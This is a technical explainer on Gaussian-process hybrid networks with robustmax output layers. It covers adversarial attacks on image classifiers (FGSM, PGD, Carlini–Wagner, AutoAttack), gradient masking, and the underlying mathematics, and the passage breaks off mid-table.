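# Robustmax Output Layers and Gaussian-Process Hybrid Networks as a Defence Against Adversarial Inputs

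## Adversarial inputs, softmax confidence and Gaussian processes

A neural-network classifier takes an input such as an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Such classifiers have two well-known weaknesses. An attacker can make the network misclassify an image with a change too small for a person to notice. The network can also put nearly all its probability on one class when the input resembles nothing in its training data. Gaussian-process hybrid networks are meant to reduce both problems by changing only the last layer. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) kept the lower layers of ordinary image classifiers and put a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, on top. A rule called robustmax then turned the Gaussian process's output into class probabilities.

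In an ordinary classifier the lower layers, or feature extractor, turn the image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits z and normalises them to sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

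### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The formal definition uses a distance between images and a perturbation budget ε. If the classifier correctly puts image x in class c, an adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε of x whose highest-scoring class is not c. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the classifier should output, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

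Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common distances. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the norm, the budget ε and the pixel scale. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) is 0.031, about 8 of 256 brightness levels. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with almost purely black and white pixels, researchers often allow 0.25 or 0.3. Bradshaw and colleagues scaled their pixels from −1 to 1, so a given ε is half as large a change relative to the pixel range.

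Such small changes suffice partly because their effects add up across many pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a score that is a weighted sum of n pixels with average weight size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn, which is 196m for a 784-pixel MNIST image and ε = 0.25. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by only about 7m if the weights are of similar size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same effect to appear.

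### Four attacks

Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and, in a single step, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ). At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

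Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if needed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses were close together. This suggests that a few runs usually come near the highest loss that gradient methods can find. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under PGD.

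The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. In its untargeted L2 form it minimises

‖δ‖² + a·f(x + δ), where f = (logit of the correct class) − (highest other logit)

The margin f becomes negative exactly when the classification changes. A search over the weight a finds the value at which the attack just succeeds. The result is a distance, so a higher average means a more robust model, provided the search worked. The attack needs logits, so using it on a Gaussian-process output requires a substitute for them.

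AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a minimum-distance attack (FAB), and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They tested more than 50 published models, and robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

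### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. One black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples against a different model and reuses them on the target. This often works because models trained on the same task tend to share weaknesses.

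An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. They concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own loss function and tuning. A defence that scores well against AutoAttack may therefore still fail against an attacker who has studied it. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) judged that adversarial training was the only empirical defence that had remained effective over time at standard perturbation budgets.

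### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail because there is no adversarial example within the budget, or because there are many but the gradient gives no useful direction towards them. The second case is called gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016). It can arise by accident. When the softmax gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, and floating-point arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where PGD was ineffective against the original model because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

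Comparing attacks can expose the problem. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack can never be weaker than the best black-box attack. If a transfer attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack, the white-box search missed adversarial examples that exist. Papernot and colleagues recorded such a case on a network they had trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, FGSM on the network's own gradients succeeded on 10.12% of images, while examples from a substitute model succeeded on 38.54%. After training with ε = 0.3, the two figures were 0.91% and 1.31%, so the larger training perturbations had given real protection against this attack at that budget.

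Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list further warning signs:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- attacks with an unlimited budget fail to reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the signs of masking do not catch every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still owe its apparent robustness to masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high white-box accuracy together with fair black-box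 accuracy as a sign of some real robustness and some masking.

### Why softmax confidence grows far from the data

The softmax depends only on differences between logits. With two classes and a gap of 2, the leading class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. The logits are weighted sums of the features, ignoring constant offsets, so multiplying every feature by ten increases the gap to 20 and the probability to about 0.999999998. The new point may be far from anything in the training set, yet the classifier gives the leading class a higher probability there than it did near the data.

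Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that softmax confidence also grows far from the data in deep networks with ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx therefore eventually enters one region and stays there. The gaps between logits then grow linearly with α, so the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every x, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, a common way of flattening the probabilities, only delays this result, because the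 gaps still grow without limit.

The theorem assumes an unbounded input space, but image pixels have a minimum and a maximum. In practice, high confidence does not require much scaling. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence, and the median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, more than 98% still received over 95% confidence. Even unscaled noise can produce confident predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to an MNIST network, which gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases. A network built on radial basis functions (RBFs), whose responses fade with distance from stored points, did so in none. Consistent with this, Hein and colleagues proved that the softmax probabilities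 of an RBF network approach equality far from the training points.

### What a Gaussian process does instead

A Gaussian process has the same fading built in and also provides a measure of uncertainty. It starts with a prior, which describes a range of possible functions before any data arrive and gives a mean and a variance for the function's value at every input. Observations then rule out functions that do not fit them. A kernel determines how far each observation's influence reaches, and with the common RBF kernel that influence decays with squared distance.

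A one-dimensional example has a single noise-free measurement, a value of 2 at position 0. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and the kernel's length scale is 1. The curve of expected values is a single hump over the measurement. The uncertainty band around the curve has zero width at the measurement and widens on both sides.

| Distance from the measurement | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
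| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The measurement has almost no effect three length scales away, where the process has returned to its prior. A linear score would have kept rising or falling along the same line.

A Gaussian-process classifier uses one such function per class, and the class with the highest value is the likely answer. Far from all training data, the functions return to their priors. If the ten classes of MNIST share the same prior, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the prediction falls back to uniform, with a probability of 0.1 for each class. The log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which in this case is log(0.1) ≈ −2.3. Bradshaw and colleagues use that number as the ideal score for a classifier that doesn't know the answer. A classifier that averages below it on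 unfamiliar data does worse than one that always gives equal probabilities, because it is confident in wrong answers.

Predictive entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, measures the same spread without needing the correct label. For ten classes, it reaches its maximum of 2.3 when all the probabilities are equal and falls to about 0.08 when one class has 0.99 and the others share the rest. A system can refuse to answer whenever the entropy exceeds a threshold. Feng and colleagues distinguish two possible sources of high entropy. The input may itself be ambiguous, like a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, or the functions that fit the training data may disagree about it. The return to the prior is an example of the second.

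### Far from the data, or very close to it

All of this concerns inputs far from the training data, but an adversarial example is, by definition, very near a real image. At a distance of 0.1 in the table above, the mean and variance have hardly changed. If the Gaussian process worked directly on pixels with a long length scale, a small perturbation would barely increase its uncertainty.

Some early results did show lower confidence under attack. The shallow RBF network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples on MNIST, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean images. That network was too simple to classify well in general. Hein and colleagues trained deep networks to give uniform predictions around noise images and were somewhat surprised to find that confidence on adversarial examples also fell. On CIFAR-10 it dropped from 1.00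 to 0.63, but confidence separated adversarial from clean images barely better than chance.

In a hybrid network, though, the Gaussian process measures distance between features, and the feature extractor can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features. The perturbed image's features may be far from those of any training example, where the class probabilities flatten, or close to those of another class, where the Gaussian process will confidently predict the wrong class. How much protection the new output layer can give depends on which of these happens and whether an attacker can choose between them.

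## How the robustmax layer turns scores into probabilities

The Gaussian-process layer gives each class a latent function, an unobserved score that takes the place of the logit. A likelihood is the rule that converts the latent values at one input into probabilities for the label. The softmax is one such rule, and the robustmax is another. For K classes with latent values f_1, …, f_K, the robustmax sets

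P(y = c | f) = 1 − β if f_c is the largest latent value, and β/(K − 1) otherwise.

With ten classes and β = 0.001, the value Bradshaw and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the class with the highest latent value gets a probability of 0.999 and each of the others gets about 0.00011. The size of the lead makes no difference, so latent values of 2.01 and 2.00 produce the same probabilities as 200 and 2.

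The uncertainty in the layer's output comes from the Gaussian process, which supplies a distribution over latent values instead of single numbers. The robustmax originated as a way to handle a different problem, mislabelled training data.

### A rule for mislabelled training data

The parts of the robustmax layer come from two 2006 papers. Girolami and Rogers's *Variational Bayesian Multinomial Probit Regression with Gaussian Process Priors* uses the multinomial probit, which adds independent Gaussian noise to every latent value and then picks the class with the largest value as the label. Kim and Ghahramani's *Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification with the EM-EP Algorithm* includes a noisy threshold for two classes, in which the sign of a single latent function determines the class and the label is wrong with a fixed probability. The paper also gives a version for K classes, but sets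 its error rate to zero before using it. With a nonzero error rate β, the probabilities in that version add up to 1 + (K − 2)β, so it is a proper distribution only for two classes.

*Robust Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification* (Hernández-Lobato, Hernández-Lobato and Dupont, 2011) presented a working multi-class version. In this model, each training example is an outlier with probability ρ. An ordinary example has the label of its largest latent function, and an outlier has a label picked uniformly at random from all K classes. An outlier can get the right label by chance, so the probability of a wrong label is β = ρ(K − 1)/K. For ten classes, β = 0.001 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.0011.

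The noisy threshold was meant to stop a few bad labels from distorting the whole classifier. Suppose a two-class model has a latent score of 10 in favour of one class, but a training example there carries the other label. The penalty for the mismatch, the negative log likelihood, is 10 under the logistic function and about 53 under the cumulative normal function (the probit). A model trained with either function can reduce the penalty by bending its latent function towards the bad label. Under the noisy threshold with β = 0.001, the penalty is 6.9 whether the score is 10, 20 or 1,000. A small bend doesn't reduce it, so the example has almost no influence. Kim and Ghahramani noted in *Outlier Robust Gaussian Process Classification* (2008) that such mismatches may come from careless labelling or from gross errors in measuring the input.

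The 2011 method was slow because, for every class, it inverted a matrix with one row per training example, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of examples. Hensman, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC for Variationally Sparse Gaussian Processes*, brought the robustmax to larger datasets, including MNIST, by summarising the data with inducing points. With N examples and M inducing points, their computation grows as NM². They had a second reason to keep β above zero, because their training method averages the logarithm of the likelihood. Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Scalable Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification using Expectation Propagation*, point out that a plain step rule sometimes assigns probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

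Bradshaw and colleagues built their networks with GPflow, a software library for Gaussian processes. GPflow's *Multiclass classification* guide covers both the robustmax and the softmax. The robustmax has a default β of 0.001, which stays fixed during training unless the user chooses to train it.

### The 2011 label-noise experiments

Hernández-Lobato and colleagues tested their classifier on four small datasets of 178 to 319 examples, with three or six classes. They split each dataset at random 100 times, training on two thirds and testing on the rest, and replaced the labels of 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training examples with random ones. They compared their classifier with a standard Gaussian-process classifier, which accounts for odd labels with Gaussian noise in the latent functions, and with one whose latent processes have heavier tails than a Gaussian. They measured accuracy within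 each class and averaged it over the classes.

| Dataset | Robust, 0% noise | Standard, 0% noise | Robust, 20% noise | Standard, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-thyroid | 94.2 | 93.9 | 89.5 | 85.9 |
| Wine | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Glass | 65.2 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 55.5 |
| SVMguide2 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 71.4 |

With 20% label noise, the robust classifier was significantly better than the standard one on all four datasets. The heavy-tailed classifier came last on each, possibly because it relied on a cruder approximation. But the robust classifier's advantage over the standard one grew with the noise on only two datasets. It rose from 0.3 to 3.6 points on New-thyroid and from zero to 1.1 on Wine. On Glass, the advantage was 4.6 points with the original labels and 4.2 with the noise.

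One explanation is that Glass contained outliers to begin with. When run on the whole dataset, the robust classifier gave seven of the 214 examples a more than 50% chance of being outliers. It had misclassified those seven every time they appeared in the earlier test splits, and the other two classifiers had misclassified each of them at least 84% of the time. The added noise also matched the model's assumption of uniformly random labels, although the researchers report similar results under three other noise scenarios.

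The "robust" in robustmax refers to tolerance of mislabelled training examples, whereas adversarial examples are given to a classifier after training. The 2011 experiments did not alter any test inputs, so their results are not evidence that robustmax resists attack. A classifier can be unaffected by the bad labels in its training set and still have a decision boundary very close to ordinary images.

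### From Gaussian latent values to class probabilities

At any given input the Gaussian process supplies a mean μ_c and a variance σ_c² for each class, by a calculation that the next section explains. The prediction then depends on the probability p_c that class c has the largest latent value. Suppose that f_c takes some particular value f. A rival f_j lies below it with probability Φ((f − μ_j)/σ_j), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If the latent values are independent, the probability that all the rivals lie below f is the product of these terms. Averaging over the possible values of f gives

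p_c = ∫ N(f; μ_c, σ_c²) ∏_{j≠c} Φ((f − μ_j)/σ_j) df

The robustmax assigns class c a probability of 1 − β when it wins and β/(K − 1) when it loses, so

P(y = c) = (1 − β)p_c + β(1 − p_c)/(K − 1)

If all the means and variances are equal, every p_c is 1/K and so is every P(y = c), whatever the value of β. Treating the scores as independent is an approximation, which Hernández-Lobato and colleagues adopted because the amount of computation then grows linearly with the number of classes. Modelling the correlations would make it grow with the cube of that number.

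For two classes the integral has a closed form. The difference between the latent values is Gaussian, with mean μ_1 − μ_2 and variance σ_1² + σ_2², which gives p_1 = Φ((μ_1 − μ_2)/√(σ_1² + σ_2²)). With β = 0.001 and a gap of 3 between the means:

- Variances of 0.25 each put the gap 4.24 standard deviations above zero. Then p_1 is 0.99999 and the final probability is 0.999.
- Variances of 4 each put it 1.06 standard deviations above zero. Then p_1 is 0.856 and the final probability is 0.855.
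- If the means are equal instead, the probability is 0.5 at either variance.

More rivals lower the probability further. If nine rivals each have a mean 3 below the leading class's mean, and all ten variances are 4, the leading class's probability drops to about 0.51. With three or more classes, equal means don't guarantee equal probabilities. If three classes have equal means and standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1, the first has the largest value 39.8% of the time, because its latent value more often lands far above the others. Falling back to equal probabilities therefore requires the classes to share a prior variance as well as a prior mean.

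Only the size of the gap relative to the standard deviations matters. Multiplying every latent value by the same positive constant doesn't change which one is largest, so the robustmax puts no limit on their overall scale. In GPflow's three-class example, training raised the kernel's variance from 1 to about 136,000. A softmax would have produced very different probabilities from latent values on that scale than from the original ones.

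### Quadrature and gradients

With three or more classes, the integral generally has no simple closed form, but it runs over a single variable however many classes there are. Gauss–Hermite quadrature approximates it by a weighted sum over a few points. The three-point version evaluates the product at μ_c and at μ_c ± √3·σ_c, with weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In the two-class example with variances of 4, and with the rival's mean set to 0, the points are 3, 6.46 and −0.46. The values of Φ there are 0.933, 0.999 and 0.408, and their weighted sum is 0.857, compared with the exact answer of 0.856.

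Training also uses p_c. The average log likelihood of an example with label c is p_c·log(1 − β) + (1 − p_c)·log(β/(K − 1)), so each example requires only one integral, to compute p_c.

For fixed latent values, the robustmax is a step function, flat everywhere except where two classes tie, so it gives no useful gradient. The quadrature averages over the distribution of f_c, so a small increase in μ_c moves a little more of that distribution above the other classes' latent values, and p_c rises smoothly. Bradshaw and colleagues could therefore train the whole network, including the feature extractor, with ordinary gradient methods.

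An attacker can follow the same gradients back to the pixels, but these gradients can be very small. In the two-class example, the derivative of the leading class's probability with respect to the gap between the scores falls from about 0.08 when the variances are 4 to about 0.00007 when they are 0.25, a drop of more than a thousandfold. A softmax on point scores with the same gap has a derivative of 0.045. Confident robustmax predictions are therefore prone to gradient masking.

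### Robustmax without a Gaussian process

Placing a robustmax on the ordinary logits of a neural network corresponds to the limit of zero variance. Each Φ becomes a step, p_c becomes 1 for the highest score and 0 for the rest, and the top class receives probability 1 − β at every input. For ten classes and β = 0.001, the confidence is 0.999 whether the input is a clear digit, random noise or a point very close to the decision boundary. The predictive entropy is about 0.01 in all three cases, against a maximum of 2.3. A softmax, by contrast, would give two nearly tied classes nearly equal probabilities.

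In this case, the gradient of the robustmax is zero almost everywhere and undefined where two scores tie. One could still train a network with a softmax and replace it with a robustmax afterwards. FGSM and PGD would then have no gradient to follow, but the same class would have the highest score at every input, so the predictions would not change and every adversarial example for the softmax network would still work. An attacker could find these examples by using the logits directly, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does.

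The robustmax converts uncertainty about the latent values into uncertainty about the class and adds none of its own. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel brings the class means together, but this wouldn't lower the model's confidence without the variance. Suppose the means of two classes still differ by 0.01. The leading class gets a probability of 0.503 if both variances are 1, but 0.999 if both are zero.

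Other Bayesian layers can also supply the variance, but they don't necessarily restore equal probabilities. In a linear layer with a Gaussian distribution over its weights, multiplying all the features by ten multiplies both the gap between the means and its standard deviation by ten, ignoring constant offsets. The ratio stays the same, so the confidence levels off instead of climbing towards 1, but it doesn't fall back to 1/K. It would do so only if the means also converged or the standard deviation grew faster than the gap between them.

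### Other likelihoods for Gaussian-process classification

*Scalable Gaussian Process Classification with Additive Noise for Various Likelihoods* (Liu, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes the main alternatives to the robustmax as versions of one procedure, which adds random noise to each latent value and then picks the largest. Gaussian noise gives the multinomial probit, noise from the skewed Gumbel distribution gives the softmax, and no noise gives the plain step rule, to which the robustmax adds a small chance of a random label.

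A Gaussian process can sit under any of them. For two classes, the leading class's probability works out as follows, with noise of variance 1 on each latent value for the probit and β = 0.001 for the robustmax:

| Likelihood | Gap 0.01, no variance | Gap 3, no variance | Gap 3, variances 0.25 | Gap 3, variances 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.502 | 0.953 | 0.942 | 0.816 |
| Multinomial probit | 0.503 | 0.983 | 0.971 | 0.829 |
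| Robustmax | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.855 |

All three become less confident as the variance grows and give equal probabilities when the latent distributions are identical. The return to uniform probabilities therefore comes from the Gaussian process and doesn't depend on the robustmax. Bradshaw and colleagues expected their findings to hold for similar hybrid networks with a softmax output.

The robustmax's advantage over the softmax is that it needs less computation. The softmax denominator contains all the latent values, so averaging the softmax over K Gaussians takes a K-dimensional integral. For ten classes, a grid with 20 points per dimension would need about 10¹³ evaluations, while the robustmax needs 20 points for each class. In *Variational Multinomial Logit Gaussian Process*, Chai (2012) replaced the softmax integral with a lower bound, after noting that the simplest such bounds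 can be very loose. His own bound was tight in simulations, but it has extra parameters that need optimising. Random sampling also avoids the grid, but its estimates are noisy.

The drawback of the robustmax is poorer calibration, meaning that its probabilities can match the actual frequencies less well. Galy-Fajou, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate*, call it an excellent choice for well-separated classes with a few outliers, but a poor one for classes that overlap. For example, a certain kind of input might be labelled A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. As the data accumulate, the variance of the latent functions shrinks and the robustmax can output only two values, 1 − β and β. Neither is close to 0.7, and a single β can't fit both the ambiguous inputs and the clear ones.

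This objection is weaker if the latent functions contain noise that more data can't remove. Kim and Ghahramani observed in 2006 that a threshold combined with Gaussian latent noise is the same as the cumulative normal likelihood, which changes gradually. On six two-class datasets, their classifier did at least as well with this noise as without it. Bradshaw and colleagues added a white-noise term to their kernels, which softens the threshold in the same way, so their output layer was closer to a multinomial probit with occasional random labels than to the all-or-nothing rule alone.

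Galy-Fajou and colleagues proposed the logistic-softmax, which replaces each exponential in the softmax with a logistic function:

P(y = c | f) = s(f_c) / Σ_j s(f_j), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Because s never exceeds 1, they could rewrite the likelihood with three sets of auxiliary random variables. Given those variables, the distribution of the latent functions is exactly Gaussian, a property called conditional conjugacy. Every training update therefore has a closed form and needs no quadrature or sampling. They report much better calibration than with the robustmax, competitive accuracy, and training up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier methods. *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification* (2026) also aims for both conjugacy and good calibration.

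## How a Gaussian process replaces the last layer of a deep network

The robustmax needs a mean and a variance for every class. A Gaussian process that takes the network's features as its input supplies them. Bradshaw and colleagues call the complete model a GPDNN. Their main MNIST model handles an image in four steps:

1. The image enters as 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values.
2. Two convolutional layers, with pooling after each, and two fully connected layers reduce the pixels to 100 features.
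3. Ten latent functions, one for each digit, take those features as input, and the Gaussian process gives a mean and a variance for each function's value.
4. The robustmax turns the ten means and variances into ten class probabilities.

The plain network in their comparison has the same convolutional layers but ends in ten logits and a softmax.

### A kernel on features

The Gaussian process compares two images through their feature vectors, h and h′. With the RBF kernel, the covariance between a latent function's values at the two images is

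k(h, h′) = σ_f² exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ_f² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale. Two images whose features are one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales. *Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson et al., 2015) treats the network and the RBF formula together as a single "deep kernel". The network's weights are then kernel parameters, like ℓ, and the same training procedure can adjust them all.

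### Why the model needs inducing points

Suppose first that the training data are N numerical measurements y with noise variance σ_n². The prediction at a new feature vector h then has an exact formula:

mean = kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(h, h) − kᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k

The matrix K contains the covariance between every pair of training points, and the vector k contains the covariances between h and each of them. Solving these equations the standard way takes on the order of N³ operations and stores N² numbers. Bradshaw and colleagues trained on up to 55,000 MNIST images, for which N³ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ and the matrix has about three billion entries. The features change whenever the network's weights change, so training would have to repeat the calculation at every step. The exact formula also no longer applies to class labels with a likelihood such as the robustmax.

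Inducing points get around both problems. The model keeps a set of M locations z_1, …, z_M in feature space, with M much smaller than N. For each class c, it describes the latent function's values at those locations by a Gaussian distribution with mean vector m_c and covariance matrix S_c, both of which it learns. Let K_Z be the matrix of covariances between the inducing points, k_Z(h) the vector of covariances between h and each of them, and a(h) = K_Z⁻¹k_Z(h). The prediction for class c is

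μ_c(h) = a(h)ᵀm_c

σ_c²(h) = k(h, h) − k_Z(h)ᵀa(h) + a(h)ᵀS_c a(h)

The mean is a weighted sum of the learned values at the inducing points, with larger weights for points close to h. The variance starts from its prior value, k(h, h). Subtracting k_Z(h)ᵀa(h) gives the variance that would remain if the values at the inducing points were known exactly, and adding a(h)ᵀS_c a(h) accounts for the uncertainty about those values.

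*Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification* (Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2014) gives these formulas. They do not include the training images, so after a matrix calculation of order M³, where M is the number of inducing points, a prediction takes about M² operations per class. For 100 inducing points, M³ is only a million.

### Why the prediction falls back to equal probabilities

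If h moves away from every inducing point, every entry of k_Z(h) shrinks towards zero, and so does a(h). The mean μ_c(h) then tends to 0 and the variance σ_c²(h) to the prior variance σ_f², whatever the learned values of m_c and S_c. If all K classes share the same kernel, the distributions of their latent values become identical. Each class is then equally likely to have the highest value, so the robustmax gives each a probability of 1/K, whatever the value of β.

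The example below has ten classes and one inducing point, with ℓ = 1, σ_f² = 1 and β = 0.001. At the inducing point, one class has a mean of 3, the other nine have a mean of 0, and all ten have a variance of 0.1.

| Distance from the inducing point | Mean of the leading class | Variance of every class | Probability of the leading class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
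| 2 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

The probability is exactly 1/K only in the limit, but the RBF kernel decays so quickly that the probability matches 1/K to three decimal places at a distance of four length scales.

The argument fails with a linear kernel, k(h, h′) = σ_f²hᵀh′, because the covariances grow with distance. This kernel is equivalent to the Bayesian linear layer described earlier, whose confidence levels off far from the data instead of falling to 1/K. In a two-dimensional test with half-moon-shaped classes, Bradshaw and colleagues found that models with a linear last layer stayed confident further from the data than the RBF hybrid did. On MNIST, the linear and RBF hybrids had similar error rates, but the RBF version had better log likelihoods, and the group used it in the rest of their work.

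The fallback also depends on the classes sharing a prior mean and variance. Far from the data, a Gaussian process's prediction returns to its prior mean function, which need not be zero. Using the same constant for every class does no harm, but if one of ten classes has a prior mean one standard deviation above the rest, it gets a probability of about 0.34 on every input far from the data. If the means are equal but one class has a prior standard deviation of 2 and the other nine have 1, that class gets about 0.24.

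All of these distances are between feature vectors. The theorem of Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks helps the hybrid when an image is scaled up without limit. The features eventually change along a straight line, so they move away from every inducing point unless they stop changing altogether. However, ordinary images have bounded pixel values, and the derivation does not guarantee that the features of an unfamiliar image will be far from the inducing points. A feature extractor can map very different images to nearby features, a problem discussed in the next section.

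### The training objective, term by term

An ideal objective would be the log marginal likelihood, log p(Y). This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the training labels after averaging over every possible latent function. That average is intractable for the robustmax. Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani derived a lower bound on it, which Bradshaw and colleagues maximise instead:

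log p(Y) ≥ Σ_n E[log p(y_n | f(h_n))] − Σ_c KL(q(u_c) ‖ p(u_c))

The bound follows from Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithm.

The sum over n measures how well the model fits the labels. Each training image contributes the average log likelihood of its label under the predicted means and variances. With ten classes and β = 0.001, this contribution is about −0.001 if the correct class is certain to have the highest latent value, −0.91 if it has the highest value with probability 0.9, and −8.2 if all ten classes are equally likely to have it.

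The sum over c measures how far the model has moved from its prior. For each class, u_c stands for the latent function's values at the inducing points, p is their prior distribution and q is the learned one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the two Gaussians is

KL = ½[tr(K_Z⁻¹S_c) + m_cᵀK_Z⁻¹m_c − M + log(|K_Z| / |S_c|)]

The divergence is zero when m_c = 0 and S_c = K_Z, where the model is unchanged from the prior and predicts 1/K for every class at every input. It grows as the means move away from zero or the variances shrink. In the ten-class example, the divergence is 5.2 for the leading class and 0.7 for each of the others, or 11.5 in total. Each training image of the leading class at that location improves the fit by 8.2, so one such image would not justify these settings over the prior, but two would. As a result, the model stays uncertain where it has few data.

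Because the fit is a sum over images, the sum over a small random batch, scaled up to the size of the dataset, gives an unbiased estimate of it. Each training step can therefore use a few hundred images instead of the whole dataset. Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani used this to train a classifier on records of 5.9 million flights. Training a GPDNN uses gradients of the bound to adjust the network's weights, the kernel parameters, m_c, S_c and the positions of the inducing points together.

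The inducing points tend to move towards the boundaries between classes. In a 2015 experiment on MNIST, Hensman and colleagues started the points at the centres of clusters of training images. Two points that began as typical sixes came to look more like a five and a four, and another became an unusual six.

### From deep belief nets to the GPDNN

Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2007), in *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes*, had already put a Gaussian process on learned features. Their feature extractor was a deep belief net, a stack of layers that learns the structure of the data without labels. They then fitted a Gaussian process to a small labelled set and sent its gradients back through the network to fine-tune the features. One task was to estimate the angle of a rotated face from a patch of the image. With 1,000 labels, the typical error was 16.3 degrees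 for a Gaussian process on raw pixels, 11.2 on the unsupervised features and 6.4 after fine-tuning. With only 100 labels, the fine-tuned model's error was 15.3 degrees, still lower than the pixel model's with 1,000. But they used exact Gaussian processes, so the computation grew with the cube of the number of labelled examples.

The 2015 deep-kernel paper reduced this to a cost that grows linearly with the number of training points, by placing the inducing points on a regular grid. It covered regression only. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, extended the method to classification and to training in batches. Their model resembles a GPDNN but differs in several parts:

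| | Wilson and colleagues, 2016 | GPDNN, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
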